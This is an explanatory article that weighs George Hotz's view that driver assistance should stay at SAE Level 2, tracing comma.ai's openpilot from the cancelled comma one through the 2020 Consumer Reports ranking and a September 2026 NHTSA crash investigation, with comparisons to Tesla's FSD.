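# George Hotz's view that driver assistance stays at Level 2, scored against openpilot, Tesla and Waymo

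## The levels of driving automation and the origins of openpilot

George Hotz is an American programmer who became known as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, and later for breaking into Sony's PlayStation 3. In September 2015 he founded comma.ai, which sells a device that owners mount on the windshields of their own cars. The device runs openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. On supported cars, openpilot steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Hotz has argued that a car that drives under a person's supervision is the product worth selling. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, ranked openpilot above its rivals in 2020. In September 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator opened an investigation into openpilot after five crashes that killed three people (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot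 over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026).

### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators classify such systems on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, set out in the J3016 standard from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, uses the same levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Level 0 covers warnings and emergency braking. Level 1 covers single functions such as lane centering, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, or adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. From Level 2 upward, the useful questions are who watches the road and who must act when the software fails or reaches its limit.

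| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot go on | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, at any moment | Lane centering and adaptive cruise control working together on a highway commute |
| 3 | The system, under set conditions | The person in the driver's seat, when the system asks | A car that creeps through a traffic jam while the person at the wheel reads, then asks for a driver when the jam clears |
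| 4 | The system, within a defined area or set of conditions | The system, which must bring the car to a safe stop | A taxi in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel |
| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system | None exists; it would be a car that could take a sleeping passenger down any drivable road |

The scale measures who is responsible for the driving rather than how well the car drives. A car that can go an hour without its driver touching anything is still Level 2 if the driver has to be ready to step in when it fails. Whether the driver's hands are on the wheel matters little. comma.ai advertises driving with hands off the wheel and eyes on the road, which is Level 2. At Level 3 the driver may also look away from the road, so the car has to cope by itself for as long as a distracted person needs to take over.

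According to the Congressional Research Service, Level 2 systems reached ordinary buyers in the mid-2010s. Level 3 followed in 2021 with a Honda. As of March 2026, Level 4 was limited to taxi and ride-hailing services in a few American cities, and no company had deployed Level 5.

### The comma one and NHTSA's letter

Hotz showed his first prototype, a modified Acura, to Bloomberg in December 2015 and promised to ship a device for less than $1,000 by the end of 2016. In response, California's Department of Motor Vehicles sent him a cease-and-desist letter accusing him of testing a self-driving car without a license. His legal defence, made in the company's first year, was that the driver had to monitor the system constantly and it therefore fell outside the state's rules, according to Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016).

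In September 2016, at a TechCrunch conference in San Francisco, Hotz announced the comma one, a small box with a camera that would replace the rear-view mirror. Electrek reported that it would cost $999 plus $24 a month for the software. Hotz rated it about equal to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The first supported car was the 2016 or 2017 Honda Civic.

On October 20 comma.ai published a defence of the comma one's safety and legality, which Crowe reprinted in *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (2016). The company described the device as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, not an autonomous car. It guaranteed that the driver could take back full control at once by pressing either pedal or the cancel button, and that the device would command the steering, gas and brakes only within the limits of Honda's own system. The company reasoned that because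 the Civic already had both functions, a better version should be legal wherever Honda's was.

NHTSA did not accept that. Its letter to Hotz, dated October 27, came with a formal order to answer fifteen questions by November 10. Tatarevic (2016) went through the questions in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. Officials wanted the installation and user instructions, a list of supported cars, the planned dates of sale and shipping, and an account of how the device's features differed from the factory ones. They asked on which roads, in which areas, at what speeds and in what traffic and weather the device was safe, what the driver had to do, and what testing supported the answers. They also asked whether the device could disturb other functions of the car, what it would do in a car it did not support, and whether a car would still meet federal safety standards with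 the device mounted over its mirror. Finally, they invited Hotz to send any other evidence that the device was safe.

Officials did not ban the comma one. They "strongly encourage[d]" Hotz to delay sales until he could ensure that the device was safe, and warned that the agency could prohibit its sale if they found it defective. He could be fined up to $21,000 a day for failing to answer, but not for selling the device.

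Officials wrote in the letter that it was not enough for comma.ai to assert that the driver remained responsible, because some drivers would very probably use the product "in a manner that exceeds its intended purpose". That worry applies to every Level 2 system. Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016) also noted that much of the letter would have applied to Tesla and other carmakers.

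Hotz cancelled the comma one in three tweets on October 28, the day after the date on the letter. He complained that the agency had opened with threats instead of dialogue, and said he would rather build technology than deal with "regulators and lawyers". Observers doubted that he had to give up. Tatarevic thought someone could answer the questions in a day. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016) suggested that the fines and the duty to sign the answers under oath had frightened him off, but it also identified a real defect, which was that the comma one sat on top of the rear-view mirror required by federal standard No. 111. The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) guessed, less charitably, that the letter gave Hotz a way out of a product that was far from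 finished. His tweets do not show which explanation is right.

Hotz soon returned. On November 30, 2016, comma.ai published the openpilot code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, along with plans for the NEO, a smartphone-based device that could run it. Both were free, and hobbyists built the hardware. At release, openpilot offered adaptive cruise control and lane keeping on certain Honda and Acura models. Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, saw the release as a way to get around regulators and improve the software quickly. Hotz, talking about the data, said that if a hundred people built a NEO, comma.ai would have the second-biggest self-driving network in the world, behind Tesla.

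### How openpilot drives a car

A camera behind the windshield films the road, and a neural network on the device uses the images to work out a path for the next stretch. Control software turns the path into requests for steering, gas and braking, and sends them over the car's own data network. This is usually a controller area network, or CAN bus, the shared wiring on which a car's computers exchange short messages. The factory controllers then carry out the requests. According to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article from the Chinese car-industry outlet 汽车商业评论, openpilot also reads the car's speed, steering and cruise-control status from the same wiring. On some models openpilot only steers, and the factory cruise control handles following and braking.

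The neural network learns from recordings of people driving, so it can hold a sensible path where there are no lane markings. VentureBeat (2020) describes it doing so through a construction site and along an unpaved road, during a demonstration of about seven miles with Hotz at the wheel. Hotz explained that openpilot follows the path a human would take, including through intersections, where there are no painted lines to follow. Engineers call this kind of network an end-to-end model because it turns camera images into a driving path without hand-written steps in between.

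In the same interview, Hotz described a known flaw in copying human drivers. Recordings of good driving contain few examples of a car that has drifted out of position. A model that only imitates them may make a small steering error, reach a position its training didn't cover, and then make a larger error. To address this, comma.ai used a simulator that redrew real recordings as if the car were some metres to the left or right, or on a different curve, so that the model could learn to correct its position. By January 2020 the company was training models in the simulator on 200,000 minutes of driving.

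Speed control lagged behind steering. In early 2020 openpilot set its speed largely by following the car in front, and it did not respond to red lights or stop signs. Hotz wanted an end-to-end model for speed too. By 2023 comma.ai offered an "Experimental mode" in which openpilot responded to red lights and stop signs.

Driver monitoring uses a camera facing the driver to check whether they are paying attention. On the device that comma.ai sold in 2020, a warning appeared after the driver had looked away from the road for four seconds. After six seconds, openpilot disengaged and began to slow the car. (A disengagement is any time the system stops driving or the driver takes over.) Undoing the seat belt or opening the door had the same effect. The software also limits how hard it may brake or accelerate, which comma.ai's website acknowledges, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a report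 on a Chinese technology site. The driver has to brake if a situation calls for more force than openpilot will command.

All of this requires a car whose gas, brakes and steering can be controlled by electrical signals, and by about 2012 many cars had all three. The gas came first, and from around 2000 the accelerator pedal in most new cars was a sensor, with a computer setting the engine's power. The United States required electronic stability control on cars from model year 2012. This feature brakes the wheels when the car loses traction, so the car must have valves and a pump that can build up brake pressure without a foot on the pedal. At about the same time, carmakers began to replace hydraulic power steering with an electric motor on the steering rack, which at roughly one horsepower can turn the wheels by itself.

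The car's controllers must also accept steering and speed commands over the network, which in practice tends to mean that the car has factory driver assistance. comma.ai's compatibility list, *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles* (2026), includes the Acura ILX only with one of two option packages. Even then, openpilot works only above 26 mph and may need help with tight turns. The oldest supported model year on the list that VentureBeat printed in January 2020 was 2015.

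### The devices

The NEO was a set of plans, but in 2017 comma.ai began selling a finished device, the EON. It was a modified OnePlus phone in a windshield mount, with prices starting at $599. The company presented it as a dashcam and development kit, and owners installed openpilot themselves. The comma two and three more generations followed.

| Device | Launch | Price at launch | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
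| comma two | January 2020 | About $1,000 | Infrared driver monitoring that works at night; one cable to the car in place of a separate adapter |
| comma three | July 2021 | From $2,199 | Three cameras: a wide and a narrow view of the road, and one on the cabin |
| comma 3X | 2023 | $1,250 | Same cameras and performance in a cheaper design; support for the faster data networks of newer cars |
| comma four | November 2025 | $999 | One-fifth the size of the comma 3X, with a new cooling system |

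The dates for the comma three and comma four come from the company's announcement, *comma.ai introduces comma three with 360° vision*, and from Robohorizon's *Comma Four Shrinks ADAS Hardware, Keeps $999 Price* (2025). The comma four's $999 price matched the one Hotz first set for the cancelled comma one nine years earlier. Computing power hardly changed after 2021, as the comma 3X matched the comma three and the comma four kept the same family of phone processor, the Snapdragon 845. comma.ai has since begun selling an adapter, from $249, that lets owners attach a desktop graphics processor and run larger driving models.

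### Hotz's role at comma.ai

Hotz was chief executive for the company's first three years, so the comma one, its cancellation and the open-source release were his decisions. He gave up the post in September 2018. TechCrunch's *Comma.ai's George Hotz ousts George Hotz as CEO* (2018) noted that he was the only member of the board that replaced him. He moved to research, and Riccardo Biasini, a former Tesla engineer, took over. VentureBeat dates the handover to 2019, but that appears to be a mistake, because Biasini's post announcing his appointment describes openpilot, released in November 2016, as almost two years old.

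Biasini left the chief executive's job in 2019, and comma.ai did not fill it. Hotz was still the company's public face, demonstrating the comma two in January 2020 and appearing as "president and founder" in the comma three announcement of 2021. In autumn 2022 he stepped back to start Tiny Corporation, a machine learning software company. By then he had done little of the daily management for some time, as he said in TechCrunch's *George Hotz, aka 'geohot,' is leaving Comma.ai for a lofty AI project*. Alex Matzner, the chief operating officer, and Harald Schäfer, the chief technology officer, were running the company.

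Hotz was still president and sole board member then, and his LinkedIn profile reportedly lists November 2025 as the end of his presidency. The comma 3X and comma four therefore came from a company that other people ran day to day, although Hotz kept formal power over it for most or all of that time. The September 2026 investigation began after he had apparently left. Biasini made the case against driverless startups in the September 2018 announcement in his own name, although parts of it resemble what Hotz was saying.

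## Why Hotz favoured Level 2, and what he forecast

In 2017 Hotz expected comma.ai's customers to stop watching the road within a few years, and the company planned its business around that. He began defending Level 2, or supervised driving, as his predicted dates slipped, but he kept forecasting cars that would drive themselves.

### The forecasts in date order

The American magazine Reason interviewed Hotz in August 2017 and published both a transcript and an article. In the transcript, *Super Hacker George Hotz*, he expected comma.ai to reach Level 3 on some stretches of road in "maybe two years" and said that solving the whole problem would take "at least another three". He predicted that after five years the contest between companies would be more or less over, and most of the world's self-driving cars would be comma.ai's. The article, *This Hacker Is Making a Driverless Car in His Garage*,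 has the boldest forecast, in which a software update turns his customers' cars into Level 4 cars within five years. The five-year limit is the magazine's wording, but it fits the conversation, in which Hotz answered "Yeah, probably" when the interviewer suggested that in five years he wouldn't have to drive himself.

comma.ai published a seven-step plan to the same end at about the same time. It dates from around the summer of 2017, because the company was then counting just over a million miles of driving data, the same total that Zaleski (2017), in *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car*, reported that August.

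By mid-2019 Hotz was more careful. In *George Hotz*, the first of his three long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he would not put a date on Level 5, saying only that Tesla would get there first and comma.ai one to two years later. (CleanTechnica's *George Hotz* (2020) reported that remark in August 2020, which makes it look a year newer than it is.) He said he was there "to play for 10 years" and to make money along the way. He offered even-money bets against companies promising Level 5 cars between 2020 and 2022, though he thought Waymo might manage Level 4 in Chandler, Arizona, by 2020 or 2021. He made modest forecasts for comma.ai, expecting a profit by the middle of 2020 and a driver-assistance product ready for general sale in about two years.

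In January 2020, an interviewer for Reason's *George Hotz* reminded Hotz of his 2017 predictions. "None of that's true," he replied, and said profitable robotaxis were a decade away.

In his second interview with Fridman, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz* of October 2020, Hotz made his best-known statement, that he would stay at Level 2 "forever". Just before that, Fridman had asked how long full self-driving would take, and Hotz guessed "in the 2020s". The next line narrows the guess to the later part of the decade, but either man could have said it because the transcript does not label the speakers. Later in the interview, Hotz looked forward to Level 3 on highways, where people could play games or watch television and have about five seconds to respond to an alert.

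He then pushed his dates further out. In February 2024, in posts on X quoted by Torque News, he said full autonomy was more than ten years away and eyes-off highway driving less than ten. He argued that a fully autonomous car would have to be a "general agent", and he expected human-level AI of that kind within twenty years. In June 2025 he still placed comma.ai two years behind Tesla, according to TBPN Digest (2025), an automated summary of a talk show.

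| Forecast made | What Hotz expected | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | comma.ai at Level 3 on some roads | 2019 | Missed |
| August 2017 | comma.ai's cars at Level 4 through a software update | 2022 | Missed |
| Mid-2019 | comma.ai profitable | Mid-2020 | Met by January 2020 |
| Mid-2019 | No Level 5 cars from the companies promising them | End of 2022 | Correct |
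| October 2020 | Full self-driving | End of 2029 | Open |
| February 2024 | Eyes-off driving on highways | Before 2034 | Limited Level 3 on sale since 2021; otherwise open |
| February 2024 | Full autonomy | After 2034 | Open |

In the about six and a half years between August 2017 and February 2024, Hotz pushed back his forecast date for cars that need no driver by at least twelve years. He was much more accurate when he forecast comma.ai's finances or bet against other people's deadlines.

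This record mixes three claims. The first, which Hotz has argued fairly consistently since 2019, is that a supervised car is the right product to sell now. The second, that comma.ai will stay at Level 2, is much stronger and hard to reconcile with the mission he gave in the same interview, which was to "solve self driving cars" while selling useful products on the way. He told Fridman that comma.ai would not have won until it reached Level 5. The third claim is that nobody will get past Level 2 soon. Hotz believed the opposite in 2017, and in 2019 he made an exception for Waymo.

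### Who pays for a crash

Hotz's stated reason for staying at Level 2 was liability. He told Fridman in 2020 that the only difference between Level 2 and the higher levels is who takes liability, and he didn't want it. This may be how he reconciled staying at Level 2 "forever" with a mission to reach Level 5. If the levels only divide up legal responsibility, comma.ai could write software that drives as well as a person and still sell it as Level 2, leaving the buyer liable for crashes.

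Hotz is half right about the SAE scale. A maker can keep a capable car at Level 2 by requiring supervision, but agreeing to pay for crashes isn't enough to make a car Level 4, because the car must also be able to stop safely by itself.

openpilot's safety design shows how large that difference is. Besides the driver's override, Hotz told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, openpilot relies on limits to steering force, braking and acceleration, so that the car never does anything too sudden for the driver to react to within about one second. With an attentive driver, a cap on braking is a sensible precaution. In a car with nobody watching, the same cap could cause a crash, because the software would be unable to brake hard for a child in the road. Hotz seemed to accept the point then. He said that a Level 4 product from comma.ai would need new hardware and could not arrive as an over-the-air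 update, which contradicts both his 2017 forecast and his 2020 remark that only liability separates the levels.

Level 2 also doesn't remove all of the maker's liability. Under American product liability law, a company can owe damages for a defective design even if the driver was careless too. NHTSA told Hotz in 2016 that declaring the driver responsible was not enough. For a while, he believed open source could get around the problem. He told Reason in 2017 that comma.ai hadn't sold anybody the software, so the regulator had nothing to recall. In 2019 the company was still shipping its device without openpilot installed. NHTSA nevertheless opened its September 2026 investigation into openpilot itself, although an investigation is not a finding of fault.

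Liability explains why a small company would prefer Level 2. Paying for every crash could ruin a firm of a dozen people, while Google could absorb the cost. Because this argument depends on comma.ai's size, we can infer little from it about what larger companies can or should build.

### From 100 miles to 100,000

His second premise was that the software was far too unreliable to run unsupervised. In October 2020, Hotz told the Lex Fridman Podcast that openpilot had an unplanned disengagement about every 100 miles, up from about every 10 miles perhaps a year before. He thought it would need to reach 100,000 miles.

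Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with openpilot always on would have 1,200 disengagements a year at one every 10 miles, and 120 at one every 100 miles. At one every 100,000 miles, they would have a disengagement about every eight years.

Getting from 100 to 100,000 takes a thousandfold improvement, or three more tenfold gains. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the pace:

| Time per tenfold gain | Improvement each year | 100,000 miles reached |
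|---|---|---|
| One year, the pace Hotz reported | 10 times | Late 2023 |
| Two years | About 3.2 times | Late 2026 |
| Three years | About 2.2 times | Late 2029 |

At the previous year's pace, openpilot would have reached the target in three years. Hotz guessed that full self-driving would arrive in the later 2020s, which allows six to nine years, so he was already assuming that progress would slow to between a half and a third of that pace. If openpilot had instead kept adding 90 miles a year, it would have needed about 1,100 years. Hotz acknowledged in the interview that even exponential improvement could take a long time, because the gap between the best system and a human was still large. But he was extrapolating from one rough comparison between two years, and early gains tend to come from fixing the most common mistakes, since rare ones take far more driving to find.

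The target is also a judgement. Electrek (2025) put the requirement for Level 4 at tens of thousands of miles between *critical* disengagements, where the driver has to step in for safety, and estimated that Tesla was then managing a few hundred. Hotz's figure covered unplanned disengagements of any severity, so the two can't be compared directly.

Disengagements are a poor stand-in for crashes because most are harmless, and a system could halve the harmless ones without becoming any safer. Hotz said in 2019 that openpilot was making tens of thousands of mistakes a week across about a thousand weekly users, with no consequences. His example was a car that went straight on when the driver wanted to take an exit.

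Drivers also affect the disengagement count. They choose where to switch the system on, and a hundred miles of empty interstate is much easier than a hundred miles of city streets. A driver who trusts the software may let it continue where a nervous one would take over, so growing trust can improve the figure even if the software stays the same. Even a serious crash may not be counted if the car drives into a stopped truck and the driver never reacts, because no one disengaged the system before the impact. About 40 percent of users in October 2020 were running modified versions of openpilot, so even a figure from the whole fleet would mix several kinds of software.

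Drivers find it harder to supervise a system as it becomes more reliable. Hotz made this argument in 2019, when he said that a system which fails only once every thousand miles "absolutely" needs driver monitoring. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would meet one failure a month, which is still dangerous because failures that rare are easy to stop expecting. Hotz thought monitoring was a much easier problem than driving. Driving software has little margin for error, but he argued in 2020 that a camera which judges attention correctly only 92 percent of the time still brings almost all the benefit, because the warnings train the driver to watch the road.

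That is probably his best technical argument for Level 2, since two imperfect safeguards can each catch what the other misses. It works if the camera misses inattention at random, because a driver who escapes one warning gets the next. It works much less well if the camera keeps missing the same people, such as those who have learned to fool it or who can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

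### The plan to become a car insurer

comma.ai's 2017 plan shows how the company meant to get from supervised driving to something better. It had already collected data and trained a driving model, and it had found a way to control existing cars by software. It was working on the next step, which was to enlarge its network of users and bring down disengagements. Four steps remained:

| Step | What comma.ai meant to do | Result |
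|---|---|---|
| 4 | Show statistically that openpilot was safer than a human on certain stretches of road | By Hotz's own figures, a thousandfold short in October 2020 |
| 5 | Persuade an insurance company to underwrite it | Depended on step 4 |
| 6 | Ship the world's first Level 3 cars "you can sleep in" | Missed; Honda reached Level 3 first, in 2021 |
| 7 | Add roads until the cars reached Levels 4 and 5 | Not reached |

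Hotz explained the middle steps to Reason. Customers would first use the software while paying attention. If the records showed that they had never needed to pay attention on some roads, comma.ai would take the statistics to an insurer, then tell drivers they could look away on those roads if they were ready to take over within 15 seconds. He wanted regulators to use the same kind of evidence and judge the system good if people with it had half as many accidents as people without it.

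The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but there are two difficulties. First, people who buy and install a driver-assistance kit may differ from other drivers, and they switch it on mostly where driving is easy, so a fair comparison needs similar drivers on similar roads. Second, the records come from supervised driving. They show how often a person stepped in, and comma.ai would have to work out what would have happened if nobody had. The promise that the driver could sleep also went beyond Level 3 to Level 4, since someone who is asleep cannot reliably wake, understand the road and take the wheel in 15 seconds.

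comma.ai expected to charge less than $5,000 for the hardware, plus a monthly subscription that would replace the customer's car insurance. By 2019 Hotz wanted comma.ai to be the insurer itself, an idea that he dated to 2017. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that openpilot would make driving twice as safe, while the data from its devices would show who the safest drivers were. comma.ai would insure those people cheaply and turn the bad ones away, leaving rivals such as Geico to cover them at very high premiums. This was his answer to how comma.ai could become a $10 billion company.

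Part of that idea could work at Level 2. An insurer that can see how its customers brake and steer can price their risk better than one that knows only their age and address, even if the software never improves. But an insurer has to pay for its customers' crashes, and a year later Hotz told Fridman that he didn't want to take liability. By then he described comma.ai as a consumer electronics company, and its launches since have been devices.

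### What people were already paying for

Hotz's third premise was that lane centering is worth money now, regardless of when full autonomy arrives. In 2019 he called it the only feature in autonomous vehicles that was adding value to people's lives. He had driven a rental car to San Diego without openpilot and found the trip much more tiring. He also claimed that in an hour of highway driving, openpilot would never touch a lane line, while a human would touch one about twice. When Fridman asked whether he had data for that, he admitted that the human figure was his own impression, although comma.ai could have measured it from its recordings.

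Hotz's argument from sales was stronger. In 2020 he said that having to sell something kept the company honest. Someone who pays $1,000 for a device presumably thinks it is worth at least that, so a company learns quickly from its sales whether it has made something useful. If it lives on investors' money instead, it can reach a milestone it set itself and still be no closer to a self-driving car.

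The company's accounts support his view on a small scale. In mid-2019 comma.ai was spending about $200,000 a month and taking in about $100,000. By January 2020, according to Reason, it was profitable and had spent $8.1 million since it was founded. In October 2020 Hotz said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it had sold about 3,000 comma twos, at $1,200 each with the car interface, and that 70 percent of buyers used them every day, which fits his count of roughly 2,000 daily users. He expected to sell 10,000 devices the following year for about $10 million, and imagined selling 100,000 a year at twice the price for $200 million.

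The loyalty of those early buyers shows that comma.ai could cover its costs with a few thousand customers, without solving self-driving first. But they were enthusiasts who had chosen a compatible car and were willing to attach a device to it, so their loyalty is not evidence of what ordinary drivers would pay.

A contributor to the Tesla Motors Club forum thread *Lex Friedman interviews George Hotz* objected that a company offering only lane keeping will be left behind once Level 4 becomes mainstream. This is a good argument against staying at Level 2 forever, but a weaker one against selling Level 2 in the meantime. Hotz also did not plan to stop at lane keeping. He wanted to extend it and adaptive cruise control together, one improvement at a time, until openpilot could handle most of driving, with customers paying for each version.

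## Cars that people own: openpilot, Tesla and the Level 2 limit

Hotz's early customers liked openpilot, but they had gone out of their way to buy it. Consumer Reports provided a more independent check in autumn 2020 by testing openpilot against the carmakers' own systems.

### The Consumer Reports test of 2020

Consumer Reports' public ranking, which Gastelu (2020) covered for Fox News on October 28, included 17 carmakers' systems. Cadillac's Super Cruise came first with 69 points, ahead of Tesla's Autopilot with 57 and Ford and Lincoln's Co-Pilot 360 with 52. In November, a longer report for the car industry, Consumer Reports' *Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), added comma.ai's comma two as an eighteenth system. The comma two came first with 78 points.

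Testers rated each system from 1 to 10 on 36 tests, using a mixture of measurements and expert judgement. The tests fell into five categories:

| Category | Tests | Where the comma two did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and performance | 20 | Kept near the middle of the lane and rarely stopped steering; close behind Tesla where lanes merged or split | Only one following distance; switched off when the driver pressed the accelerator; harsh braking and acceleration |
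| Keeping the driver engaged | 4 | One of the two best driver monitors, with Cadillac's; kept working when the driver steered around a pothole | No fault named |
| Ease of use | 7 | Drew its planned path and the car ahead over live video of the road | Screen sat between the mirror and the backup camera display, which could disorient the driver |
| Clear when safe to use | 3 | Gave the driver good information about when it was available | Did not restrict itself to suitable roads, as only Cadillac's did |
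| Unresponsive driver | 2 | Warned the driver when it detected inattention | No fault named |

The testers fitted the comma two to a 2020 Toyota Corolla LE, the same model in which they tested Toyota's own system, which scored 40. Because the car model was the same, the 38-point difference came mostly from comma.ai's device and software. But the result may not carry over to other cars. Stumpf (2020), in *Consumer Reports Ranks This Aftermarket Driver Assistance Kit Above Tesla Autopilot*, pointed out that some Hondas allow much less steering force than some Toyotas, so openpilot would probably have done worse in an Accord.

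The score measures how well openpilot helps a driver. Some of the points were for watching the driver and for letting the driver steer alongside the software, features that would be useless in a car with nobody at the wheel. The road testing was also too short to measure rare failures. Testers drove a 30-mile loop several times and made repeated runs on a track. Hotz's figure is one unplanned disengagement every 100 miles, so three laps of that loop would produce about one.

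Seven of the tests covered adaptive cruise control, including smooth braking, the choice of following distance and the response to a car cutting in. Consumer Reports listed no test in which the car approached a stationary vehicle at highway speed, as happened in several of the crashes that NHTSA is now investigating.

comma.ai does not seem to have defended its title in 2023, when Consumer Reports ranked 12 systems. Motor1's *Ford BlueCruise, GM Super Cruise Rank Highest In Consumer Reports ADA Test* names eleven of them, all from carmakers. Ford's BlueCruise won with 84 points, Toyota had risen to 65, and Tesla had fallen to seventh place with 61. Ford and General Motors earned extra points for infrared cameras that watch the driver's eyes, which comma.ai and Cadillac already had in 2020. The 2020 result is good evidence that a small company could beat the car industry at Level 2 that year,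 but it can't tell a buyer in 2026 whether openpilot is still ahead.

### openpilot in 2026

By October 2026 comma.ai counted more than 30,000 cars on the road with its devices and about 414 million miles driven. It had sold about 3,000 comma twos by October 2020, so the business had grown roughly tenfold in six years. That is healthy for a firm with a few dozen employees, but well short of the 100,000 devices a year that Hotz had imagined.

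comma.ai has changed its training method more than its product. In 2020 its simulator redrew real recordings from slightly different positions. With openpilot 0.10, in 2025, the company introduced a "world model", a neural network that generates the video a camera would record if the car moved in a given way. comma.ai can use it to train the driving model to recover from its own mistakes. The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe a driving model trained entirely in a world-model simulator, the result of a project that began in 2016.

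Owners still get fairly modest features. For the comma four, comma.ai advertises lane centering, adaptive cruise control and a dashcam with online storage, but not driving to a chosen destination. The company's *Supported Cars* list, which covers 332 models, gives minimum speeds. In cars with limits like the Acura ILX's, openpilot is little help in a traffic jam.

comma.ai has been more ambitious than its feature list. In February 2022 it announced that by the end of the year openpilot would drive its staff to a Taco Bell restaurant without a disengagement, in a production car. It tagged the post with left turns, right turns, stoplights and "level2", as quoted in the notes for *openpilot 0.9.0*. For comma.ai, then, Level 2 did not mean staying on the highway. The company was planning for a car that could make the whole trip while a person kept watch, which fits Hotz's view that the levels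 are about responsibility.

### The federal investigation of September 2026

NHTSA opened investigation PE26007 on September 21, 2026. It covers openpilot and about 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices. Officials listed five crashes in which cars fitted with these devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and eleven others were injured in four of the five. According to Lambert, the agency learned of the crashes from companies' crash reports, a consumer complaint and contact with police.

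汽车商业评论 and IT之家 give details of three:

| Date and place | Car | What happened | Evidence about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Missouri | 2020 Honda Accord | Hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries | Police and court papers cited by Honda say the driver set the cruise control to 80 mph and fell asleep |
| February 2026, Ascension Parish, Louisiana | 2022 Toyota RAV4 | Appears to be the crash in which a RAV4 hit an empty police car with its warning lights on, killing two back-seat passengers | The device seems to have been running FrogPilot, another developer's version of openpilot |
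| July 2026, near Mona, Utah | 2021 Toyota Corolla | Hit a stationary sedan at about 56 mph | openpilot was on board; whether it was driving is unconfirmed |

The other fatal crash killed one person. Lambert found four of the five reports in NHTSA's public data, and the missing one is probably the report on this crash.

It is unclear how many of the cars openpilot was driving. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) reports that the system was on or engaged in all five crashes. Lambert, quoting the agency, and Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, say only "multiple" crashes, which is the safer reading. A device that is on may only be recording video, and where openpilot was engaged, it may have been steering while the factory cruise control handled the brakes.

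Modified software makes it harder still to assign responsibility. Anyone may make a fork of openpilot, which is a separately maintained copy of the program. comma.ai's rules forbid forks to weaken driver monitoring or remove the limits on control commands, but not every device necessarily follows them. In its crash report on the Louisiana case, the company wrote that the device appeared to be running third-party software. That may be a good defence if the fork's changes caused the crash, but it would be a poor one if the fork had kept comma.ai's driving model and that model failed to recognise the police car.

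Neither comma.ai nor Hotz had answered TechCrunch's requests for comment when IT之家 relayed its story on September 27. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation, and NHTSA can close it, investigate further or eventually seek a recall. No later step was public by early December 2026. The figures are not enough to calculate a death rate, because comma.ai's 414 million miles may include driving with openpilot switched off.

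### Stopped cars and inattentive drivers

Hotz admitted in 2019 that openpilot handled stopped cars poorly. comma.ai still warns on its website that stopped vehicles in the same lane can affect openpilot's performance.

This weakness is dangerous at high speed. A car at 80 mph covers about 36 metres a second. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, which is fairly firm but not an emergency stop, it needs about 213 metres to stop. An emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared takes about 80 metres. openpilot deliberately limits its braking, so it has to detect a stopped car early, or the driver has to brake.

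Hotz's answer was driver monitoring. The comma two first warns a distracted driver after four seconds, and at 80 mph a car travels about 143 metres in that time. The camera can break a driver's habit of looking at a phone for half a minute, but it can't do much about a glance that begins just before a police car comes into view.

The Missouri crash raises a more basic problem, because the camera is supposed to catch a sleeping driver. Investigators have to find out whether comma.ai's monitoring was running, whether it recognised that the driver had stopped paying attention, and what it did next. If openpilot controls the car's speed, it can slow down when the driver ignores the warnings. If it only steers, it can sound an alarm or stop steering, but cutting the steering at 80 mph may make things worse. Consumer Reports recommended in 2020 that if the driver doesn't respond, a system should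 keep working, bring the car safely to a stop and call for help.

The same weakness has appeared in much larger companies' cars. Krisher (2021), in *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles*, reported an investigation of 765,000 Teslas after 11 crashes at emergency scenes injured 17 people and killed one. In 2024 NHTSA began investigating Ford's BlueCruise after two fatal crashes. In the first, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on a Texas interstate (SiliconANGLE, *Ford probed in US after fatal collisions in self-driving cars*, 2024). Consumer Reports had ranked BlueCruise first a year earlier, with extra credit for its driver-facing camera.

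Hotz was therefore right that a Level 2 system needs a camera that watches the driver, but the Ford case suggests that a good one is not enough. The driver and the software can also fail at the same time. Fortune (2022) described a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, that killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3 after neither the driver nor Autopilot braked for a truck crossing the road.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

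FSD (Supervised) does far more than openpilot. It changes lanes, makes turns and drives through intersections with traffic lights, but Tesla classes it as Level 2 and requires the driver to pay full attention. Owners were still using it under the "Supervised" name in September 2026, when Castillo reminded drivers to be ready to take over. In March 2026, Level 4 was still limited to taxi and ride-hailing services, so no American owner had a Level 4 system that would let them stop supervising.

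In October 2025 NHTSA estimated that 2,882,566 Teslas had been equipped with FSD, nearly a hundred times comma.ai's fleet. The estimate counts cars, and some of their owners may rarely switch FSD on.

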